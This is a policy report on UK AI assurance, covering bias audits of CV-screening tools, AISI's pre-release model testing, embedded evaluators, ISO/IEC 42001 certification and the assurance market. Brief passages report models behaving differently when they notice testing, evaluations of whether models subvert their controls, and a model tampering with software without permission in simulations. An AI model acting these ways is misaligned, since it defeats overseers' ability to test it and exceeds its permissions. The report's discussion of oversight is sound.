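The vendor might also recognise the auditor's queries and treat them differently. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. White-box access makes this much harder to hide. It also lets the auditor confirm that the version under test is the one employers use, and calculate which parts of a CV most affect its score. But nobody can tell whether a large neural network is fair just by reading it.

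For a bias audit, good records are often more useful than the code. An auditor who has the full model but no applicant records can see how a hiring tool calculates scores, but not how many qualified women it has rejected. What the auditor can examine depends partly on who hires them. An employer can usually supply its applicants' records but not the vendor's model, while a vendor can supply the model but may not know who turned out to be good at the job.

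### Running a test that neither side reveals

Auditors sometimes need to keep secrets too, because a vendor that saw the test CVs in advance could train its tool to do well on them. AISI has the same difficulty with its tests for dangerous biological knowledge, and laboratories don't want to hand over their unreleased models.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a pilot that tackled both problems. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran it with staff from AISI and Anthropic. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that can run a program on data while hiding that data from everyone, including the machine's owner. The test went as follows:

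1. Anthropic and AISI each put their secret material on their own server, along with a fake version in the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the test using the fakes, and attached rules on how it could use the real material and who would see the results.
3. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. They could also check, through an outside verification service, that the enclave was running exactly the software they had approved.
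4. The servers sent the real material to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave ran the test, released the results to the researcher and shut down, leaving nothing behind.

The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of AISI's secret tests. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. They would probably take much longer with real secrets at stake, so the pilot is better evidence that the steps work than that two wary organisations could complete them quickly.

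The pilot still required some trust. It relied on Nvidia and Microsoft to verify the enclave, and the researcher could see the model's architecture, which a laboratory would normally want to hide. OpenMined has since announced the first such evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model.

The method would suit the CV tool well. An auditor could run 1,800 real applications through the tool without showing them to the vendor or seeing the model. But this is black-box access with records, so the auditor would not learn why the tool rejected someone. The vendor would also have to agree to take part.

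### When nobody has to act on the result

New York's law requires an employer to publish the result of an audit, but not to stop using a tool that the auditor finds to be biased. The theory is that applicants can use the result to decide whether to let the tool assess them. By March 2024 the researchers could find only about 20 published audits in a city with some 200,000 employers, and some published earlier had disappeared.

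These figures may make the law look worse than it was. Many employers don't use such tools, and others had decided that theirs fell outside the law because a person makes the final choice. But auditors described completed audits that their clients had chosen not to publish. An applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer has no tool, skipped the audit, or withheld it because it disliked the result.

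Interviewees said that the law gave auditors a standard test and led some companies to adopt wider safeguards. A rejected applicant could also use a published audit as evidence in court, so employers were afraid to publish one. Companies are less willing to submit to scrutiny voluntarily when a bad finding has more serious consequences. By contrast, the ICO audited recruitment tools by consent and with good access, but did not publicise individual companies.

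The Ada Lovelace Institute favours compulsion at each stage, with auditors given a legal right to data, regulators given powers to inspect, and tools that fail kept off the market. Earlier research points the same way. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji and colleagues, 2022) reviewed audits in finance, health and environmental regulation and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make those who use algorithms accountable. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, found that private-sector ethics audits often lacked external reporting and any measure of success.

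### AISI, a state tester that has to ask

AISI avoids the problem of payment because taxpayers, not the laboratories, fund it. Its more than 100 specialists can also draw on security information that private auditors lack. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to stop a release or make a company share a model.

In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from tests of leading models' safeguards and their abilities in hacking, chemistry, biology and acting as agents. Later that year it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and tested OpenAI's o1 jointly with its American counterpart. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes AISI as the only non-American tester with access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release in 2026. Within a week AISI publicly warned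 that the model could hack into critical infrastructure previously thought secure.

The Mythos warning suggests that a tester can depend on goodwill without softening its findings. So does a report of 28 September 2026, in which the UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tampered without permission with software that others relied on.

AISI has also offered its main testing software, Inspect, for free since April 2024. Testers use it to give a model a series of tasks, let the model use tools or hold a long conversation, and score the answers, sometimes with another model as the marker. Institutes in several other countries and independent evaluators now use it. Sharing the software lets outsiders repeat a test and look for mistakes, including mistakes by the marker, but it doesn't give them access to unreleased models.

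AISI's access began to look fragile in September 2026. On 10 September, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first, and that this was already the policy for every new frontier model.

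The White House then reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported this, following a Telegraph story on 11 October. The next day, Narayan told Parliament that the government had worked to "retain access" for AISI, which was now testing the latest models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was probably longer for Anthropic's models, since the company had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 10 September. Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His statement is therefore good evidence that AISI was testing new models again, but it does not show whether AISI ever got Mythos 5.1.

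### Access by law or by agreement

Supporters of statutory access can argue that the companies with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse a voluntary test. A legal right would also let AISI write a harsh report without risking its access to the next model. The ICO already has a right of this kind under data protection law, so there is a precedent in British regulation.

The argument for voluntary agreements is that they can produce better tests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits long co-operation, with daily contact at critical times, for uncovering complex weaknesses that a single evaluation might miss. A company compelled by law could hand over the model but give as little help as possible. Parliament would also have to define which models the law covered and what access meant, and both definitions could soon become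 outdated.

A more serious obstacle is that OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and a British law could not easily reach a model that they had not yet offered in Britain. They could respond by launching later in the UK, or the US government could forbid them to comply. Stan notes that earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the law could reach it more easily.

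Even so, a modest right of access looks worthwhile, perhaps as a condition of selling the most powerful models in Britain. It would not have overridden an American ban, but in September the White House only made a request, and a company with a legal duty to AISI would have had a good reason to refuse. Laboratories could still offer more access than the law required.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

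Even a tester with full rights of access to the finished model would miss some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that serious problems can arise while a company is still using a model internally, and that other risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo, which tests models for deception, had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to do embedded evaluations itself. But the paper's third reason, that models may notice they are being tested, rests on experiments as well as argument. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the firm's earlier work with OpenAI showed that this awareness affects how models behave, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

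In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, an American nonprofit, had begun work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

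| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad risk assessments, with access like an employee's | An agreed subject for each, such as whether models try to subvert their controls (Apollo) or how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are (Transluce) |
| People and time | Six staff, with company equipment and workspace | Pilots, with six staff for four months from Apollo and a team for six weeks from Transluce |
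| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it, and METR can disclose that it happened | OpenAI can remove confidential information, and Apollo can explain publicly what limited its work |

Anthropic's terms give wider access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. One advantage of a narrow scope is that readers can tell what the assessors were supposed to examine. Apollo Research, for example, lists four areas for its pilot, including whether training encourages subversion and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

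An outside assessor may be free to publish its conclusions but not all the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information beyond what it noted was important to its conclusions.

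Anthropic's reason is plausible, and METR's openness about the gaps is much better than silence. But readers of the November assessment cannot check most of the reasoning and have to rely on METR's judgement, which makes METR's independence more important. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot withdraw its supervisors' access.

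Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled who should pay for this work either. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Accenture is large enough to lose Anthropic's business without much harm, but that may be less true of Faculty, the specialist AI firm within Accenture that will lead the evaluations.

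## Who vouches for the assurers: standards, accreditation and a new profession

An employer that commissions a bias audit of its CV tool has to trust the auditor's competence and honesty, and can rarely check either. Buyers in older industries have the same problem and rely on a chain of organisations to solve it. Experts agree on a technical standard, a certification body checks companies against it, and an accreditation body checks the certification body. Someone who buys a certified fire door therefore doesn't have to visit the factory or know anything about the people who tested the door.

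### The chain for AI

For AI, the chain starts with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It is a management system standard, so its requirements apply to how an organisation runs its AI work. To comply, a vendor of CV tools must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks, and assess how its systems could affect individuals and society. It must also audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from and giving people a way to report harm. The vendor can leave out a control if it can justify doing so.

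Auditors from a certification body then read the vendor's documents, interview staff and sample records. If they are satisfied, the body issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, and auditors return at least once a year to check whether the vendor still follows its procedures.

UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* names two more standards, which apply to the certification bodies themselves. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets requirements for competence, impartiality and consistency for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. ISO/IEC 42006, which dates from 2025, adds requirements specific to AI. One of these, included in the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from India's accreditation board, NABCB, bars a certification body from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection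 or risk management. It also bars the body from acting as a client's outside data protection officer.

This rule is clearer than the ones New York's bias auditors set for themselves, but it still lets the vendor choose and pay its certification body, and switch to another one next time.

UKAS, the national accreditation body, checks the certification bodies. Its assessors examine each body's procedures and staff and watch its auditors at work with real clients. For ISO/IEC 42001, UKAS has watched audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. UKAS and accreditation bodies in other countries also assess one another.

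UK law does not require certification bodies to be accredited, and an unaccredited one can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that look much like any others. The employer therefore needs to find out who issued the vendor's certificate and whether UKAS or a foreign equivalent has accredited that body. UKAS runs an online service, CertCheck, for checking this.

### What UKAS has accredited so far

By September 2025, seven certification bodies had nearly completed UKAS's pilot and 12 more had applications in progress. BSI (2025) announced on 17 November that it was the first to gain accreditation. It already had the Dutch equivalent, and it gained an American one in March 2026 (BSI, 2026). Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported that month that ISOQAR had also been accredited, and LRQA has announced that it has too. All three companies were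 among the original seven. UKAS has since closed the pilot and now handles new applications as part of its ordinary work.

BSI's announcement, *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked firms selling AI audits. The worry is reasonable, but BSI also sells the alternative. It represents the UK in the international work that produces these standards, sells copies of them, and charges companies for certification against them. Buyers should know about this combination of roles, even though BSI has held it in other fields for decades and UKAS's impartiality rules should keep the certification business separate from the rest.

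UKAS accreditation can also cover bodies that certify people. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government complained that no certificate of skill in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. PECB, a Canadian company that trains and certifies professionals, now has UKAS accreditation to certify people who implement ISO/IEC 42001 or lead audits against it. These certificates show that someone can audit a management system, but not that they could carry out a bias audit.

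### A certified vendor with a biased tool

Suppose the vendor of the CV tool has an accredited certificate, and a bias audit then shows that the tool selects 60% of qualified men and 45% of qualified women. This could happen even if nobody in the chain made a mistake.

The vendor's policy might require it to calculate the impact ratio for each new version of the tool and investigate anything below 0.8. Its engineers calculated a ratio of 0.83, recorded it and released the tool. The certification body's auditor read the policy, found the record, interviewed an engineer and concluded that the vendor was following its own procedure. A UKAS assessor might have sat in on the visit and seen a competent audit, even though the tool rejected 220 qualified women.

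ISO/IEC 42001 requires the vendor to consider how its tool could affect applicants, but it sets no limit on the gap in outcomes between men and women. A good auditor might ask why the vendor had never compared outcomes for qualified men and qualified women. The auditor could report a failure to meet the standard if the vendor's own impact assessment had listed rejecting qualified women as a risk and nobody had designed a test for it. But auditors have only a few days to cover a whole company, and many would not get that far.

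The vendor might instead hold a certificate it should not have, for example because it skipped the impact assessment or ignored complaints from employers. The employer could then complain to the certification body, and to UKAS if that did not work, and the vendor could lose its certificate. That is a real penalty, but only for breaking procedure. A vendor that followed a poor procedure would keep its certificate, at least until an auditor challenged the procedure itself.

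The certificate is weak evidence that the gap does not exist, but it is still useful to the employer. A certified vendor should know which version of the tool each customer is using, have someone responsible for handling complaints, and have to show an auditor next year what it did about them. An employer that discovered the gap would probably get it fixed sooner than if the vendor had no such system.

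Publicity about certificates tends to blur this distinction. UKAS, announcing BSI's accreditation, described ISO/IEC 42001 as a framework for "ensuring that systems are safe, transparent and aligned with recognised principles", which no management system standard can ensure. Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reports that Dynascale, a group that makes AI and workforce management software, gained its certificate with "zero non-conformances". The result is to its credit, and nobody has suggested that its products are biased. But the auditors assessed how the company manages its AI, so a customer who wanted to know whether the software treats workers fairly would still need to have it tested.

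### Testing the product, and a free questionnaire

BSI offers such a test. Its Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service examines a system's algorithms, models and data to verify that the system performs as intended. BSI measures bias with techniques from ISO/IEC TR 24027, so two of its teams should measure the same tool in the same way. This service would be much more informative about the CV tool than a management system certificate, provided the client asked BSI to compare qualified men with qualified women.

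The UK government suggested that BSI's testing could one day lead to a certificate for auditors who follow ISO/IEC TR 24027. That document is a technical report. It describes kinds of bias and ways to measure them but contains no requirements, so an auditor cannot pass or fail against it. Before auditors could be certified, someone would have to write a standard that states which measures to use and when.

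The AI Standards Hub exists partly to get more British organisations involved in writing standards like that one. This matters because charities and small firms, unlike large technology companies, usually can't afford to send people to years of committee meetings. DSIT funded the hub, which publishes information on standards in development, trains people, commissions research and holds an annual summit. According to Metrology News, the March 2026 summit in Glasgow was about how standards, measurement and assurance fit together.

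Certification is also expensive for a small company. In 2024 DSIT planned a free alternative called AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment based on ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and an American framework for managing AI risks. A draft asked organisations, for example, whether they kept a record of their AI systems and had defined what fairness meant for them. DSIT wanted to build the tool into government procurement, so that officials could use suppliers' answers when deciding what to buy.

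AI Management Essentials was modelled on Cyber Essentials, a basic security scheme that many companies joined because the government requires it for some contracts. AI Management Essentials might have spread for the same reason, but the 2025 roadmap does not mention it, and DSIT does not appear to have published a final version before the government broke up the department in July 2026.

A questionnaire like this is first-party assurance, and a vendor that wants a contract has an incentive to give favourable answers. It could still be useful if the buyer asked for evidence. A buyer that asks "Do you test for bias?" will learn more if it also requests the last three test results.

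### How big the market is, and who is in it

Ministers often describe AI assurance as an industry worth more than £1 billion. The figure comes from Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, which summarises the consultancy's research for DSIT. DSIT paid £159,725 for about four months' work, according to Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of contracts.

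Frontier estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK in 2024, employing 12,572 people and contributing £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA), roughly the value of what they sell minus what they buy from other businesses. DSIT divided the firms into four types.

| Type of firm | Number | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms, such as large consultancies | 182 | 35% |
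| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

Only about one in six of the firms counted as AI assurance suppliers treats assurance as a core part of its business, and the largest group consists of companies that build AI. The count covers anyone selling advice, training, help with procedures or technical tools for testing AI, but excludes universities and charities, which don't provide commercial services. A developer that sells a bias dashboard with its CV tool could therefore count as a supplier of assurance, even though it would be poorly placed to audit that tool.

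The specialists contributed about £360 million of the £1.01 billion, an average of £4.3 million each. DSIT describes most of them as very small or medium-sized, so a few larger companies probably account for much of the £360 million. Specialists and developers together employed 96% of the workforce. The remaining 215 firms had about 500 people between them, or two or three each, so even a well-known consultancy may have a very small AI assurance team.

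Some of these estimates are rough. DSIT put London's share of suppliers between 47% and 69%. It interpreted the rise in specialists from 17 in an earlier study to 84 as rapid growth, which is probably right, but the researchers may also have searched differently. The 2025 roadmap gives the total as more than 524 in the minister's foreword, but about a page later it refers to "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms" without explaining how the two figures are related.

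The forecasts deserve more caution. Frontier calculated that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing as it had over the previous five years, which means about 18% a year. Ten months later the roadmap raised this to more than £18.8 billion, "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed", without showing the calculation. That would require growth to average about 30% a year for 11 years.

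The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* estimated the GVA of the UK's entire AI sector at £11.8 billion. For assurance to reach £18.8 billion without growing faster than the AI sector as a whole, that sector would have to become nearly 19 times as large. This is conceivable, since the AI sector doubled between 2023 and 2024, but few industries keep up such growth for a decade. Even supporters of the assurance market give different forecasts. When the government launched its consortium on assurance in June 2026, the official text gave the £18.8 billion figure, but a techUK director quoted in the same announcement expected the market to grow sixfold.

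None of these figures measures quality. The Financial Times' *Big Four Firms Race to Develop Audits for AI Products* (2025) reported that services sold as assurance vary widely and can amount to light-touch advice. An executive at one of the four largest accountancy firms told the paper that neither his firm nor its rivals were ready to give complete assurance of an AI model, because a model can change and won't always react the same way. His caution is persuasive because these firms, which audit most of Britain's largest companies, could earn a great deal from AI.

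### Three ways to improve the assurers

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to help customers tell good assurance from bad. It left out certifying the AI products themselves.

| Route | What it vouches for | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person's skills and conduct | It suits a field where every job is different | It needs training and qualifications that barely exist |
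| Process certification | A method, such as a way of doing bias audits | Customers know what they are buying | It is slow and costly, and the methods are still changing |
| Accreditation of firms | An organisation's competence and impartiality | Other countries recognise it | There are few standards to accredit firms against |

Professional certification usually means passing a course or an exam. Registration is stricter because an official body assesses a person's skills and experience against a professional standard and, in fields such as dentistry, can stop someone from practising. The government's model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets standards for people who work in security and recognises different specialisms.

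The government also took its evidence against process certification from cyber security. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, certifying a product typically takes between six months and a year, and in a 2021 survey many firms said they had opted out because of the cost. Small assurance firms might opt out of process certification for the same reason. A bias auditor with a certified method might also have to keep using it after researchers had found a better one.

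The government chose the professional route because it thought the market was not mature enough for the other two routes. Assurance firms combine techniques differently for each client, so it is easier to assess an auditor's competence than to prescribe her methods in advance. The government planned to begin with auditors, whose work is more established than other kinds of assurance, and it wanted a code of ethics and a list of necessary skills in place before any register.

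The choice is defensible, but the roadmap's reasoning is a little awkward because it also states that accredited certification of management systems may be the most feasible way to improve assurance firms in the near term. Events have supported that statement. BSI gained its accreditation two months after the roadmap appeared, while the profession still had no published code a year later. Accreditation moved faster because it could use existing institutions and standards.

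Another objection to relying on a profession is that expulsion may be a weak penalty. An accountant or dentist who loses their registration loses much of their livelihood. But if registration is voluntary, an expelled AI auditor can keep working for any client who doesn't check the register. A register has power only when clients insist on it or the law reserves certain work for the people on it.

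Another limit of registration is that it covers individual auditors, while their firms usually decide what they examine. A skilled and honest auditor may work for a company that agrees to a narrow scope or softens her report to keep the client. A code of ethics would give her grounds to object, and auditors at other firms would be expected to do the same. That has some value, but accountancy has long had codes of ethics and still has scandals.

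Finally, registration would not settle what counts as a good result. Two registered auditors could both examine the CV tool, one using the impact ratio and the other comparing qualified applicants, and reach opposite conclusions without breaking any rule. Doctors have treatment guidelines as well as a register, and AI auditors would need similar guidelines.

### What an AI auditor needs to know

DSIT commissioned the Alan Turing Institute to research what skills a register should test. The research found that every auditor needs to understand the risks of AI and how to reduce them, the relevant law and ethics, and the sector where the system is used. Auditors also have to judge effects on society as well as technical compliance. People who audit governance need more leadership and strategic skill, while those who assess the technology need to understand complex models in depth.

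The bias audit of the CV tool shows why this is a lot to ask of one person. Someone who knows only the statistics could report a ratio of 0.83 as good news, and a lawyer might not think to ask how many applicants were in the sample. An employer will often need a small team, so a register that recognised different specialisms would be more suitable than a single title.

The institute also found no clear or affordable way into the job. Assurance firms train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and often not practical enough. National descriptions of related occupations include many of the right skills but don't mention AI audit or explain how the skills fit together. Existing courses in privacy, cyber security, data science and internal audit each cover part of the work.

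In-house training may produce good auditors, but customers cannot compare one firm's training with another's. It also favours large firms, which can afford to train people and replace those who leave. A shared list of skills would help most with these problems, and may be more useful than the code of ethics.

### The consortium

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after promising it in the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it. The other founding members are UKAS, BSI, NPL, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute, along with the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the standards expert Adam Leon Smith. techUK runs an advisory group for industry.

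The consortium has an initial term of one year. BCS lists what it should produce in that time:

- a framework of the skills that AI assurance requires
- a voluntary code of ethics, and a process for registering people who follow it
- an account of what information assessors need from their clients
- recommendations on data standards, and on how British qualifications could gain recognition abroad
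- recommendations on how to expand the profession and eventually give it formal status

By September the consortium was still working on all the main items. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a conference about the roadmap, described the code, the skills framework and the map of information needs as "underway", and noted that the field still had no agreed skills framework or professional body. None of the three appears to have been published by early December. The consortium's own timetable runs to the middle of 2027, so they are not late by that schedule, but the roadmap had been expected to produce results sooner.

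The people writing the code also run the institutions that would have to use it, which is both the membership's obvious strength and its weakness. BCS, which runs professional registers, had already called for AI assurance professionals to be registered, and its deputy president made the general case again in September (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). UKAS charges for accreditation, and BSI for certification. Each may sincerely believe in its own method, but none has much reason to conclude that Britain needs less certification. The Ada Lovelace Institute is the member most likely to speak for people such as rejected job applicants, and no organisation representing workers is among the founders.

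The consortium also has to avoid creating a purely British profession. Smith chairs another group, the AI Quality Infrastructure Consortium, which UKAS helped to establish so that countries would recognise one another's AI certificates. He argues that without common standards, companies will face incompatible national rules. A British vendor would prefer to pay for one assessment instead of five, but an assessment is only valid where its criteria apply. A certificate for a management system might be equally valid in London and New York, while a finding that a CV tool is lawful would not be.

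### The fund and the Centre for AI Measurement

The roadmap also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to test highly capable AI, with applications due to open in spring 2026. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still described the fund in those general terms in July.

Most of the money seems to have gone to a new Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, the national measurement laboratory. The government announced the centre in January 2026. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) put the government's investment at £10.5 million, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* described the centre as part of the £11 million fund. If both are right, about £500,000 is left for everyone else, unless the centre passes some of its money on. In September, techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritise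 "as it opens for applications".

DSIT gave NPL the contract directly, to run from April 2026 to March 2030. Its published justification was that there was no competition "for technical reasons" and no reasonable alternative. This is plausible, since Britain has only one national measurement institute. But a fund meant to encourage a varied market has mostly gone to a public laboratory. That may be the better use of it, because private firms have little reason to pay for basic research on measurement that their competitors could use for free.

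Measurement science could improve AI assurance by making people state how uncertain their results are. A laboratory that weighs something reports a margin of error, and can trace its scales through a series of comparisons to an international standard. AI test results often come as a single number. The bias audit of the CV tool found a gap of 15 percentage points between qualified men and qualified women, with 400 people in each group. Allowing for chance, the tool's underlying gap could reasonably be anything from about 8 to 22 points. An employer that saw this range would know that the problem was real, and that next year's figure might be quite different even if nobody changed the software.

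The margin of error accounts only for chance variation. Crick (2026) points out in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a prospective user also needs to know the conditions of a test and how far its results apply elsewhere. Fairness also has no agreed reference, as mass has in the kilogram. NPL could create reference sets of CVs for every auditor to use, but if the sets became public, vendors would soon train their tools on them.

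The centre was asking for evidence on which testing problems to tackle first until 9 October 2026, so it is too soon to expect results.

### Supply without demand

These measures should make better assurance available, but they give companies few new reasons to buy it. DSIT found that demand was below its potential, and noted that more British customers were seeking assurance because of foreign laws, such as the EU's AI Act and New York's bias-audit law.

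Frontier's analysis helps explain why better supply may not be enough. Frontier identified four barriers to growth: information asymmetries, uncertainty about the AI market, coordination failure and positive externalities. An employer that can't tell a good auditor from a bad one has little reason to pay more for the good one. A register or accreditation could help with that, and a consortium could help with coordination. The externality is a different kind of problem because when an employer pays for a bias audit, much of the benefit goes to applicants, who pay nothing and usually never hear about it. The employer may therefore decide the audit isn't worth the price, even if it can see how good the auditor is.

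Economists usually recommend a subsidy or a legal duty in such cases. Frontier's five policy suggestions were incentives to use assurance, greater awareness, accreditation, research funding and consortiums. The roadmap's main actions cover research and the assurance profession, but give ordinary employers no incentive to commission an audit.

In 2024, the Social Market Foundation made a more forceful proposal, calling for a three-year plan to introduce mandatory assurance standards and £50 million in payments for companies that reached set technical goals. The payments would encourage people to invent better tests, but only the mandatory standards would make reluctant employers use them.

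Supporters of the voluntary approach can point to other sources of demand. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that investors want evidence of assurance before investing, insurers consider it when deciding what to cover, and buyers increasingly write it into contracts. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025), written with the American Center for Democracy and Technology, examines market and regulatory reasons for professionalising the field. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, the report argues that companies may adopt assurance voluntarily to win customers' trust and reassure investors.

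Insurers are the most promising of these because they lose money when they misjudge a risk, which gives them a reason to care whether an audit is any good. But the risks they care about will be the ones they cover, so an insurer that expected few rejected applicants to sue would have little reason to worry about a biased CV-screening tool.

Existing law can create some demand too. The DRCF notes that Ofcom's online safety guidance recommends that companies consider outside assessments when they judge the risks of their services. A company that ignored this recommendation would not necessarily break the law, but it might have to explain its decision to Ofcom. Other regulators could write similar guidance without new legislation. The ICO, for instance, could tell employers that it expects an independent bias audit of any tool that rejects large numbers of applicants.

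The best argument against a general legal duty to commission audits is that Britain doesn't yet have enough good auditors. If Parliament required every employer with a CV tool to commission an audit next year, Britain's 84 specialist companies could not do them all properly. New, less careful firms would do the rest, and many employers would choose the cheapest.

This is a good reason to delay a duty, but a weak reason to rule one out. Firms will train more auditors if they expect demand for audits, but at the moment they can only hope for it. A duty that covered only high-stakes uses such as recruitment, and started in three years, would give the consortium time to finish its work and give firms a reason to invest. The government could act sooner by requiring evidence from companies that want to sell AI to the public sector. It planned to do this with AI Management Essentials, and could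 revive that plan without a new law.

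## What the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires

A government department that used the CV tool to recruit civil servants would have to describe it in a public record under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), whereas a private employer can use the tool without publishing anything about it. The standard consists of a template, guidance on filling it in, a policy on who has to do so, and an online repository of the completed records.

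### What transparency means here

The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* defines algorithmic transparency as "being open about how algorithmic tools support decisions". Information about these tools should be complete, understandable, free and easy to find. An algorithmic tool is a product, application or device that uses complex algorithms to support or solve a specific problem, so the term covers statistical models as well as AI.

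Transparency in this sense means describing a tool and its place in a process, not explaining a single decision. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's 2020 *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* includes a list of questions from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. He asks whether someone could explain in general how an algorithm works, and separately whether they could tell an individual how it reached its conclusion in her case. A department might publish a very good description of its CV-scoring tool and still not know why the tool gave a particular applicant a low score.

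The CDEI thought publishing source code could be "a red herring". Most people can't read code, and it doesn't show how staff use a tool's results.

A department writes the record about its own tool, and the ATRS team checks only that the language is clear and all relevant fields are complete, so a record is not an audit. The UK government's official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), states that this review "is not an assurance exercise for the tool itself". If a department wrote that its CV tool was fair, the ATRS team could publish the record without anyone outside the department having tested the claim.

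### The exam results of 2020

In summer 2020 the pandemic prevented pupils in England from sitting their exams. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in each subject. Its algorithm then awarded grades based largely on the school's results in earlier years, with the best grades going to the pupils at the top of the ranking. A brilliant pupil at a school with weak past results could therefore lose a grade or more. In very small classes Ofqual relied on the teachers' predictions, which tended to be generous, and private schools had more small classes. Nearly 40% of A-level grades came out lower than teachers had predicted. After protests, the government abandoned the algorithm within days.

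*Designing transparency for government AI*, a 2026 article on the OECD's website, uses the exams case to show why governments need a standard, and argues that secrecy made many such controversies worse. That is only partly true of the exams, because Ofqual published more than 300 pages on its method on the day the A-level results came out. Pupils and schools needed a shorter explanation, early enough to object.

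The CDEI had started its review before the exam results and published it that November. It found that nobody could easily discover which algorithms public bodies were using. One newspaper investigation had found about 140 of 408 councils using privately developed tools to assess risk. Academic researchers had found 53 of 96 local authorities using algorithms to predict, assess risk or help make decisions. The CDEI recommended requiring all public sector organisations to publish information if their algorithms had a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals. It argued that people can stop using a company whose methods they dislike, but can't opt out of essential public services.

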